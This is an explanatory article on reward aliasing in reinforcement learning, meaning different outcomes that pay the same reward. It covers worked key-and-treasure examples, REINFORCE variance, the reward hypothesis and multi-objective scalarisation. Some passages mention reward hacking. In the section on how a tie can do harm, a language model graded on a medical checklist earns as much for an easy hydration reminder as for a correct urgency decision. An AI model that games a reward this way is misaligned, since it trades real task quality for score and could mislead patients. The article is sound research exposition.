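# Outcomes that pay the same reward: how reinforcement learning agents confuse them, and learned features that tell them apart

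## How a reinforcement learning agent learns from one number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent, takes an action. Its surroundings, called the environment, then change in response and return a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play backgammon and Go, and they now use it to train language models too.

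The reward has to express the agent's whole goal. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, call this the reward hypothesis, the idea that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of one received number. In one of their examples, an agent controls a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The agent receives a list of sensor readings and chooses a temperature and a stirring rate. Its reward is the rate at which the bacteria produce the chemical. This is usually called a scalar reward because it is one number rather than a list.

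Different events can therefore give the same reward. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an office robot collects empty soda cans and earns +1 for each. It can drive around searching, which drains its battery, or stand still until somebody brings it a can, and the reward is the same. Sometimes the designer wants such a tie. In their tic-tac-toe example, Sutton and Barto choose to count a draw and a loss as equally bad. An outcome is what happened (the state, the action and the object involved), and a tie between different outcomes is called reward aliasing. Some ties are harmless and others slow learning badly, because of how the agent uses the reward.

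### A key, some apples and a treasure

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built a task that illustrates the difficulty. An agent starts in a room with a key, then collects apples for reward in a second room. In the third, a final reward is behind a door that opens only if the agent picked up the key. Picking up the key gives no reward. In the version in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), the key room lasts 15 time steps, the apple room 60 and the last room at most 10. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, reduced the rooms to a one-dimensional track.

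A smaller version of the task, with made-up numbers, can be worked out by hand. At the first step, the agent either takes the key or leaves it. It then passes ten spots, each holding an apple half the time, and collects every apple it finds. If it has the key, it opens the door and takes a treasure. The treasure and each apple give a reward of +1.

A state describes the situation, including everything about the past that affects the future. (Sutton and Barto call this the Markov property.) So the state in the apple room must include whether the agent is holding the key. An observation is what the agent receives from its sensors, which may be less than the full state. For example, a camera pointed at an apple does not show what the agent is carrying. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule p(s′, r | s, a) for the probability of the next state s′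 and the reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

One run from the key room to the door is an episode. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards that come after it:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The example uses γ = 1, so the return is the reward from apples plus the reward from treasure.

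The value function v(s) is the agent's average return from state s under its current policy. The action value q(s, a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time. The ten spots yield five apples on average, so taking the key is worth 6, leaving it is worth 5, and the starting state is worth 5.5. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage of an action as q(s, a) − v(s), which is +0.5 for taking the key and −0.5 for leaving it. These two advantages are all the agent needs to learn about the key, but it has to estimate them from episodes.

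### Learning from whole returns

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls Monte Carlo methods and temporal-difference learning the two foundational paradigms of reinforcement learning. A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and learns from the complete return.

REINFORCE is the simplest method of this kind for improving a policy. The policy has adjustable parameters, written θ, which are usually the weights of a neural network. After each episode the rule raises the log-probability of every action the agent took, in proportion to the return that followed:

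Δθ = α Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ

The term ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely, and α is a small step size. A larger return after the action makes the update larger. The action probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of the others.

The choice to take or leave the key needs only one parameter, θ. Let the probability of taking the key be σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half at θ = 0. At that value, the slope of the log-probability of the choice is 1 − σ(θ) = +0.5 if the agent takes the key and −σ(θ) = −0.5 if the agent leaves it. Here are two episodes that could easily occur, with the change each makes to θ before scaling by the step size.

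| Key | Apples | Treasure | Return | Slope | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taken | 3 | 1 | 4 | +0.5 | +2 |
| left | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.5 | −3 |

The two pushes average −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, θ falls from 0 to −0.05, and the probability of taking the key falls from 50% to 48.75%, even though taking it, as the agent did in the first episode, was the better choice.

The first return was 3 + 1 and the second was 6 + 0, but the rule uses only the totals, 4 and 6. A return of 5 can mean four apples and a treasure, or five apples and no treasure. Seeing a return of 5 lowers the chance that the agent held the key only from 50% to 45%, so it gives almost no information about the key. Pairs like the one in the table are fairly common. When one episode with the key and one without are drawn, the keyless episode has the higher return about a quarter of the time, and the two returns are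 equal another 16% of the time.

### Bias and variance

These errors cancel over many episodes. In the example, the expected return rises with θ at a slope of 0.25, which is the gradient the agent needs to estimate. The pushes from REINFORCE also average exactly 0.25, so REINFORCE is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Variance measures how widely the single estimates scatter around their average. Here it is about 8.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.9, more than ten times the gradient. The agent needs about 130 episodes before the typical error of its average is as small as the gradient itself.

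The usual first remedy is to subtract the value of the state from the return, so that the rule multiplies by Gₜ − v(sₜ), an estimate of the advantage. This would not have changed the average for the two episodes in the table, whose pushes become −0.75 and −0.25 and still average −0.5. Over many episodes, however, the average push stays at 0.25 while the variance drops to 0.625, so the agent needs about 10 episodes instead of 130. All the remaining variance comes from the number of apples. If every episode had exactly five, every episode would give a push of 0.25. With a hundred spots instead of ten, the apple count has ten times the variance, and the agent needs ten times as many episodes.

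Hung and colleagues derived the general form of this. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. The variance of the apple rewards is part of the denominator, so when it is large, the ratio falls in inverse proportion to it. Their experimental results are consistent with this. On the key task, an agent with a standard recurrent network and no discounting learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, and did worse as the researchers raised the variance. In a related task, the agent has to look for a coloured square in the first room so that it can pick out the match in the third. An agent with an external memory learned this when the apples gave no reward, learned it slowly when each apple gave one point, and failed to learn to look for the square when each gave five.

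Discounting also reduces variance, but it introduces bias. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and with γ = 0.96 it counts for less than 2%. Distant apples then add less noise to the sum, but the treasure also counts for less, and running more episodes does not correct this.

### Learning from the next step

Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end of the episode. After each step it adjusts the estimated value V of the state the agent has just left, and it uses the estimated value of the next state as a stand-in for the rest of the return:

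V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on slightly more information. Suppose all values start at 0 and α is 0.1. The first time the agent opens the door, it receives a reward of 1 for the treasure, and the value of standing at the door with the key rises to 0.1. In the next episode with the key, the value of the state one step earlier rises to 0.01. The increase in value spreads back towards the key room by about one step per episode. Q-learning, a widely used variant, applies the same update to action values, using the highest action value available in the next state.

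Many algorithms combine the two rules. An actor-critic method adjusts its policy much as REINFORCE does, but evaluates each action using a value function (the critic) learned from temporal-difference errors.

A value is still a sum, however. The state just after the agent takes the key is worth 6, and that number does not separate the five expected apples from the one treasure. Meulemans and colleagues make this point about value functions in general. Their experiments suggest that the sum is a good basis for decisions but can be slow to learn. On their track, with 100 steps between key and door, an agent that received the true action values learned almost at once to take the key. When a neural network had to learn the action values from experience, the same method needed more data, because the network had to fit all the apple rewards to find the small difference that the key makes.

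### Encoders and feature vectors

A table with one value for each state works for a toy problem. A camera can produce far more images than any table could hold, so the agent computes its values and its policy with a function that has fewer parameters than there are states. The first part of that function is usually an encoder, a neural network that turns an observation into a fixed-length list of numbers called a feature vector, or embedding. In the memory agent that Hung and colleagues built, the encoder takes in the camera image, the previous action and the previous reward, and the rest of the network works from the resulting vector. If two observations have the same vector, later parts of the network cannot tell them apart from that vector alone.

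An encoder can describe outcomes as well as situations. For example, it could encode an apple as (1, 0) and a treasure as (0, 1). The entries of each vector add up to the reward, +1, and the vector also records which outcome occurred. Over an episode with three apples and a treasure, the vectors sum to (3, 1), while the scalar return is 4. In the table, the second entry would have totaled 1 in the episode with the key and 0 in the episode without it, so comparing the episodes on that entry would have correctly favored the key.

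But those vectors came from someone who already knew that apples and treasures were worth telling apart. A learned encoder starts without that knowledge, so whether it gives them different vectors depends on its training. If the training signal is the reward, it is +1 in both cases, and the agent gets no record of whether an apple or a treasure produced it.

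## Reward aliasing: different outcomes that pay the same

Reward aliasing occurs when two different outcomes x and y have the same reward, r(x) = r(y). In the key task, an apple and the treasure both give +1, and taking the key and leaving it both give 0. Many tasks give a reward of 0 at nearly every step, so aliasing is very common, but most cases are harmless.

Whether two outcomes tie depends on the reward function as well as on the outcomes. If the designer raised the treasure's reward to +2, the treasure would no longer tie with the apple, even though nothing in the rooms had changed.

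### Similar problems

In state aliasing, the agent's internal representation confuses different states of the world. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) called this perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) has an example with two dark rooms. One holds a treasure, which gives +1 at every step forever. The other holds a tiger, and the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.9, being in the treasure room is worth 10 and being in the tiger room is worth 0. But the rooms look the same from inside, so an agent that enters both equally often and learns by temporal differences gives "dark" a single value of 5. It then values both doors at 4.5, when the correct values are 9 and 0. The rewards in the two rooms differ, so this is not reward aliasing. An apple and a treasure in plain view are the reverse case,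 because they look different but give the same reward.

Two states can also have the same value but different rewards. Suppose one square gives +1 and ends the episode, and another gives 0 but leads to a square that gives +1. Without discounting, both are worth 1. The key example is the reverse, because taking the key and leaving it give the same reward, but taking it is worth 6 and leaving it is worth 5. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines what goes wrong when a reward function mixes up reward and value, and one of the conditions it identifies is a state with high value and below-average reward.

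Whole episodes can also tie, even when no two outcomes do. If the treasure gave +2, it would no longer tie with an apple, but three apples and the treasure would still have the same return as five apples. Giving each outcome a different reward therefore does not help a learner that adds the rewards up.

A reward can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents that receive the wrong reward because of a sensor error or a software bug. Such an agent may prefer a state where a faulty sensor gives the maximum reward, even though the true reward there is small. This problem is separate from aliasing, since it can occur when no two outcomes have the same reward, and giving two outcomes the same reward can be correct. The two problems overlap when outcomes get the same reward despite a difference the designer cares about.

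### Where the term comes from

The term "perceptual aliasing" is older than "reward aliasing", and Whitehead and Ballard used it in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*. "Reward aliasing" seems to have started with Meulemans and colleagues in 2023, who used it for a version of the key task in which the treasure gives the same reward as some of the apples.

Researchers who train language models have since coined related terms. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use "profile aliasing" for different sets of scores that add up to the same reward. They score each answer on correctness, format and length, so a correct answer in the wrong format, [1, 0, 0], and a wrong answer in the right format, [0, 1, 0], both get 1. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say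 to How They Think*, use "textual reward aliasing" for different internal computations that produce the same text and so get the same reward. The "stage-aliasing gap" in *RubricEM* (2026) is a form of state aliasing. It is the value an agent loses by choosing the same action at task stages it cannot tell apart.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider ties that a designer creates by simplifying a reward function. They call one reward function a "simplification" of another if it turns some preferences between policies into ties, keeps the existing ties and reverses no preferences.

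### The argument that ties are harmless

If the designer really does not mind whether x or y happens, it is hard to see what a tie could cost. The argument has three premises:

1. The designer gives each outcome a worth and judges a policy by the total worth it can be expected to produce.
2. The reward for each outcome equals its worth, so x and y tie because the designer is indifferent between them.
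3. The agent finds a policy with the highest expected total reward.

It follows that the agent's policy is also the best one by the designer's standard. To see why, let N(x) be the expected number of times a policy produces outcome x. Without discounting, the policy's expected return is

J = r(x) · [N(x) + N(y)] + the rewards from all other outcomes.

Only the sum N(x) + N(y) matters. All else being equal, a policy that produces x three times and y once scores the same as one that produces x once and y three times. If getting x takes longer or spoils a later reward, that loss appears in the other terms. The argument is valid, so one can object only to a premise or to the scope of the conclusion.

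The worth of a behavior is not always the sum of the worth of its outcomes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task as a set of acceptable policies, among which the designer is indifferent. In one of its examples, with two states and two actions, three of the four policies are acceptable. Any reward function that makes those three optimal also makes the fourth, unacceptable policy optimal.

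Suppose a robot has two safety checks to do, and the designer will accept it skipping either one but not both. Suppose also that the state at the second check does not record whether the robot did the first. If there is no penalty for skipping either check alone, there is none for skipping both. A penalty of 1 for each skip gives totals of 0 for skipping neither, −1 for skipping either one, and −2 for skipping both. Every acceptable policy now scores higher than skipping both, but the designer has had to break the intended tie between the acceptable policies to achieve this.

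Designers may also give the same reward to outcomes they value only roughly equally. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the designer. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each room cleaned. This is safe in the sense that a set of rooms with a higher reward is never worth less, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen were worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom would get a higher reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 versus 1) despite being worth less (2.5 versus 3).

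Even the safe version gives a robot with enough battery for one room no reason to choose the kitchen over the attic. If the robot can act at random, the reward can also once again rank a worse policy above a better one. Always cleaning the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen nine times out of ten, and otherwise doing nothing, earns only 0.9 on average but is worth 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions that rank policies differently will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one function is constant.

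The remaining premise, that the agent finds the best policy, leaves out how the agent learns it. Abel and colleagues note that reward has two roles, to define the task and to give the agent "bread crumbs" that help it learn, and they study only the first. These roles can conflict. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward matching the true goal exactly, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, is often hard to learn from.

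A similar gap has been proved for merged states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, lists what happens when an agent treats several states as one. If the states have the same optimal value for every action, both planning (calculating a policy from a known model) and Q-learning still find the best policy. If they share only the best action and its value, planning still finds the best policy, but Q-learning may never converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed while it learns.

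### How a tie can do harm

Giving two outcomes the same reward can misrepresent the goal when one matters more than the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) discusses language models that receive points for each item on a checklist for medical answers. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can receive as many points as a reminder to drink water. Because the reminder is easier for the model, maximising the expected score does not favour getting the decision right over giving the reminder. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not as a proof of what training will produce.

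A tie in reward can also stop an agent from separating states that look alike. The agent in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) groups camera images into classes and looks for classes that mix different states. After each action, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state and compares the total with its existing estimate. In a deterministic world, the difference is zero if no class mixes different states. If the differences within a class vary by more than a threshold, the agent concludes that the class is mixed.

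Suppose one class contains two doors, and opening either ends the episode. If one door gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the agent opens them equally often, the estimate is 0.5. The rewards differ from it by +0.5 and −0.5, so the variance of the differences is 0.25. If both doors give 1, the variance is 0 and the agent keeps them together. It loses nothing while the rewards stay the same, but if one door stops giving a reward, the agent has no separate value to update for that door. Equal rewards can also delay a split that the agent already needs. In the apple room, an agent collects the same rewards with or without the key, so it has no evidence that it needs to remember the key until it reaches the door.

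Credit assignment suffers when a learner uses the reward to identify what happened. If the agent that picks up the key half the time finds the treasure, it must have taken the key, but if it finds an apple, the chance that it took the key is still 50%. Of every eleven rewards of +1, on average ten come from apples and one from the treasure, so knowing only that the reward was +1 raises the chance that it took the key to 54.5%. Meulemans and colleagues tested a learner that uses the reward this way, and it did noticeably worse when the treasure and apples gave the same reward. REINFORCE and Q-learning, which only add rewards together, would do hardly any better if the treasure gave 1.01.

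A result may also earn the same reward however the agent achieved it. If a good plan and a reckless guess both win, a single win gives the learner no reason to prefer the plan.

The last kind of harm appears when the rewards change. An agent that has learned only that taking the key is worth 6 cannot work out the key's new value when the treasure's reward rises from 1 to 3. If it had stored the expected outcomes as (5, 1), for five apples and one treasure, it could calculate the new value as 5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 8 without playing another episode.

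### Four cases

An apple and a treasure are both worth +1. The designer may well value them equally, and if so, the tie does not change the best policy, which is still to take the key. Whether the tie slows learning depends on the method. The tie matters for a learner that identifies outcomes by their rewards, and for any learner that will face new rewards later.

**A room crossed with the vase intact or broken.** A robot earns +1 for reaching the far side of a room. The direct path takes 8 steps and breaks a vase, and the path around it takes 10. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.93 on the direct path and 0.91 on the other, so the best policy breaks the vase. The designer did not ask for that, but both endings earn the same reward, so any small advantage determines which path is best. A penalty of 0.03 for breaking the vase would be enough to change the best policy here, but it is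 generally hard to choose a penalty for such damage, known as a side effect. Abel and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found it hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall.

Sometimes the designer cannot break a tie by changing the reward values. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* considers rewards that depend only on the current camera image. Many states of the world produce the same image, which is called state aliasing, and these states must all get the same reward. If the vase is out of view, the intact vase and the broken one are therefore tied.

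**A win by luck or by skill.** Suppose a gamble wins a game 20% of the time, a careful move wins 80% of the time, and every win gives a reward of 1. If the agent tries each once, the careful move does better 64% of the time, the results are the same 32% of the time, and the gamble does better 4% of the time. Over many games the average rewards approach 0.2 and 0.8, so rewarding lucky and skillful wins equally slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. A bad method that happened to succeed on every training problem would be more serious, because no amount of repetition would distinguish it from a good one.

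Suppose an agent can take either of two routes, each 6 steps long, with a reward of −1 per step. Both routes have a return of −6. If nothing else differs, the designer has no reason to care which route the agent takes or whether it alternates. The tie is harmless unless one route later closes or starts to carry a larger penalty.

### Distinguishing too much

An agent can also make the opposite mistake by treating "an apple collected while carrying the key" as a separate kind of outcome. That outcome occurs only if the agent took the key, so the learner gives the key credit for apples the agent would have found anyway. Meulemans and colleagues observed this in an earlier method that used the full state as the outcome and barely outperformed REINFORCE. They also proved, for a simplified task with one decision at the start and one reward at the end, that extra detail about past actions never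 reduces the variance of their estimate and can increase it. The proof assumes the learner already knows exactly how each action affects each outcome. With that knowledge, the reward alone is the best description, even when different outcomes give the same reward. They argue for telling the apple from the treasure because a real agent has to learn those effects from experience.

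## Whether one number can state the goal, and what separate rewards add

If two outcomes have the same reward but the designer cares about the difference between them, the obvious fix is to change one of the rewards. That works only if some set of rewards can express the designer's goal. According to the reward hypothesis, such a set always exists.

### The case for a single number

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) builds on the same idea with a bolder claim, that intelligence, with all its abilities, serves to maximise reward. The paper distinguishes this claim, which is about the abilities an agent picks up while pursuing one goal, from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, and perhaps persuade children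 to make less mess.

Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 at every step before the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. All moves before the last therefore earn the same reward, as do all wins relative to each other. AlphaZero still discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory.

Silver and colleagues hold that one number can also represent several objectives, as a weighted combination. They say an agent can use other signals as well, such as predictions of what it will observe next, in reply to the worry that the reward alone gives it too little to learn from. An agent that learns to tell an apple from a treasure by sight is therefore consistent with their view.

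The hypothesis is easy to prove when the goal is for the agent to follow a particular policy, with one correct action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a reward of +1 for the correct action and −1 for any other. But a designer who can write down that reward already knows what to do in every state, so the proof is not much help in practice.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a scalar reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or to imitate, but dispute that it is enough for goals with several parts. They argue that a weighted sum rules out some good compromises. Some preferences also put one objective strictly first, such as comparing options on safety and considering speed only when safety is equal. A large enough weight on safety reproduces that ranking for a short list of options, but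 no single number reproduces it when both quantities vary continuously. Finally, they argue that an agent that has seen the separate components can adapt almost at once when the weights change, while one that has seen only totals has no information to adapt with.

Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising a scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the scalar problem is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry.

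### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent passes through two states and chooses left or right in each. The designer accepts the two policies that choose different actions (left then right, or right then left) and rejects the two that repeat an action.

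Write r₁ for the reward in the first state and r₂ for the reward in the second. The two acceptable policies have a combined return of

[r₁(left) + r₂(right)] + [r₁(right) + r₂(left)].

The combined return of the two unacceptable policies is the sum of the same four rewards as that of the two acceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn 10, the returns of the unacceptable ones add up to 20, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of the four rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

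The same thing happens on a grid where the task is "always move in the same direction" and the state is only the agent's position. The reward for moving north from a square cannot depend on whether the agent moved north before.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, no reward did so for some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. More of the sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and could differ in value among themselves.

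The check is an algorithm that either returns a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but the designer has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

The proof assumes that the agent's state at the second choice doesn't include the first choice. If it does, a reward of +1 for choosing differently the second time solves the problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that several other formalisms can express the same ranking of four policies. One is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks relevant past events and sets the reward accordingly. Another applies a nonlinear function to the total Markov reward. A third is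 linear temporal logic, which states a task as a logical condition on the sequence of events.

### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a different definition of a goal. For Abel and colleagues, a task could be any set of acceptable policies. For Bowling and colleagues, a goal is a preference between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

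1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: a preference for A over B survives when a coin toss replaces either one with the same third option, C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
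5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a number u(h) for each history h, such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. Those four are enough to define a reward if it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is u(after the step) − u(before the step), and these rewards add up to u. The fifth axiom allows a reward that depends only on the latest step.

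The two-state task fails the fifth axiom because the designer prefers the second choice to differ from the first. The preference between left and right therefore reverses depending on the first choice, but multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can only shrink or remove it, not reverse it.

Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule this case out from the start, because the two policies produce identical histories and so must be equally good.

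Goals with several parts tend to violate the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery company wants the highest average speed score with an average safety score of at least 0. A fast plan scores 10 for speed and −1 for safety, a moderate plan scores 4 and 0, and a careful plan scores 0 and +1. The fast plan breaks the safety limit, so the company prefers the moderate one. If a coin toss then replaces the chosen plan with the careful plan half the time, fast-or-careful averages 5 for speed and 0 for safety, while moderate-or-careful averages 2 and 0.5. Both meet the limit and the first is faster, so the preference reverses, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals need not fit the reward hypothesis.

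This could be a flaw in the hypothesis or in the goal. Bowling and colleagues call the axioms rationality axioms, but a company that has to meet an average safety limit by law is not obviously irrational. Their theorem doesn't settle which is flawed, but it does show exactly which preferences someone has to reject to defend the hypothesis.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends the argument to biological drives such as hunger and thirst. It concedes that having many drives does not refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can merge them into one number, and if their relative importance depends on the situation, the state can include the situation. But it argues that drives act as minimum requirements, and that these break independence. Whether they do depends on what the minimums apply to. A point for each day on which food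 and water both stay above their minimums is an ordinary reward, while a minimum on long-run averages behaves like the delivery company's safety limit.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) questions whether the reward is the goal. It compares a reward function to a sentence, whose symbols mean nothing until something gives them a meaning, and asks what a reward of "7" means. On this reading, Abel and colleagues found a limit on what one notation can express, and the goal is something else, such as a ranking of policies. The comparison suits reward aliasing because two outcomes with a reward of 7 share the same symbol, but the designer may still judge them differently.

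### Vector rewards and scalarisation

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector reward after each step, with a separate component for each objective, and adds these vectors up into a vector return. To choose an action, it needs a scalarisation function, or utility function, which turns a vector into a number. The simplest is a linear weighting, which multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results.

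Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is a reasonable compromise, and no other policy on the list is at least as good on both objectives. (Such a policy is Pareto-optimal.) Give the first component a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the second a weight of 1 − w. The scores are then

10w, 10(1 − w) and 4.

At w = 0.5 the first two policies both score 5, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 5. The compromise always scores 4, so no linear weighting makes it the best choice. A user who values a policy by its smaller component scores the three policies 0, 0 and 4, and so selects the compromise.

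The same gap appears in a common test problem in which a submarine looks for treasures that differ in value and in how long they take to reach. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with ten Pareto-optimal policies, and linear weightings can select only four of them.

This does not yet refute the reward hypothesis, since a designer can give a single reward at the end of each episode, equal to the smaller component of the return. The policies then receive 0, 0 and 4, and an ordinary agent learns the third. But the designer cannot apply this rule step by step. If one step gives (4, 0) and the next gives (0, 4), the smaller component is 0 both times, but the smaller component of the total is 4. Linear weightings avoid this problem because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same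 result as weighting their totals.

With a nonlinear utility, the best action can also depend on the rewards so far. An agent that has collected (4, 0) should look for the second component, but in the same place with (0, 4) it should look for the first. The state therefore has to include the running total. Vamplew and colleagues add that with discounting it also has to include the time step, because the agent may reach the same place with the same total at different times, and later rewards count for less.

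So for a fixed utility that applies to each episode, one number is enough if the agent has the right memory. The reward vector is more useful when the utility changes, because the agent can rescore its known policies from the stored components, as in the key task when the treasure's reward rose. Successor features, explained in a later section, use the same idea. The components also help people understand a decision by showing what the agent gave up and what it got in exchange.

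### Averages and single episodes

A user who values the smaller component of the return has to specify whether that means the smaller component of the average return or of each episode's return. Suppose a policy tosses a coin at the start of each episode and then earns either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Its average return is (5, 5), whose smaller component is 5, but the smaller component in every episode is 0.

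Researchers have a name for each way of scoring the policy. With U for the utility function and G for the vector return of an episode:

- The scalarised expected return is U(E[G]), the utility of the average return.
- The expected scalarised return is E[U(G)], the average of the utilities of single episodes.

| Policy | Utility of the average return | Average utility per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
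| Always (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |

The right choice depends on who bears the result. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a logistics company that wants fast deliveries and low fuel use, and cares about the averages because it makes many deliveries. A patient weighing a treatment's benefit against its side effects gets only one outcome, so a good average over other patients doesn't help.

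The logistics company is a counterexample to the reward hypothesis if it scores averages by their smaller component. Two options worth 0 then combine into one worth 5, which violates the independence axiom. The patient is not a counterexample, because each history has a utility and the patient wants the highest average, which satisfies the axioms of expected utility. The patient's agent still needs to remember its running total.

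When the utility is linear, the two scores are always equal. That is why the distinction never comes up with an ordinary scalar reward.

### Value function interference

Keeping the rewards separate creates a new problem for agents that learn average values. Suppose an agent first chooses between two corridors. The right corridor leads to a return of (4, 4). The left one leads to a room with two doors, one worth (10, 0) and the other worth (0, 10). The user values each episode by the smaller component of its return, so both doors have a utility of 0 and the agent picks between them at random.

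Q-learning stores one vector for the left corridor, and this vector settles near (5, 5), the average of what follows. Its smaller component, 5, is greater than the 4 from the right corridor, so the agent goes left every time and every episode is worth 0.

Vamplew and colleagues named this value function interference. In single-objective learning, two equally good actions have the same average return, so the choice between them doesn't affect the values of earlier states. With vector returns, two actions can have the same utility but very different returns, and the average of those returns may have a different utility. The tie is between utilities rather than rewards, but the harm is similar. The agent treats the two doors as interchangeable when it chooses, and mixing their returns then distorts the value it has stored for the corridor. A linear utility again avoids the problem, because if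 two vectors have the same weighted sum, so does every mixture of them.

They tested this with tables of values rather than neural networks, in problems small enough to check by hand. The utility was twice the reward's first component minus the product of the other two. In the first problem, the agent makes a single choice. One action pays (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. The other always pays (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 16 − 9 = 7. The first action is better in every episode, but its average reward is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5.

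Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, the agent ended up choosing the worse action in all but one trial. Only very high learning rates worked. A high rate keeps the stored vector close to the most recent reward instead of the average, and they doubt that such rates would work in more complex random environments.

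The only randomness in the second problem comes from the agent. From the starting state A, the agent goes to state B or state C and then makes one more choice.

| First move | Second action | Return | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| to B | first | (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| to B | second | (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
| to C | first | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| to C | second | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

Going to B is clearly right, but if the agent chooses at random between the two equally good actions there, the stored vector for B drifts towards (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, and the agent goes to C. A mixture of the two B vectors has a utility above 7 only if one of them makes up more than about 85% of it. The failures were most common at middling learning rates, which tend to leave the stored vector halfway between the two B vectors. A low rate keeps it near one of them for longer, and a high rate makes it jump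 from one to the other.

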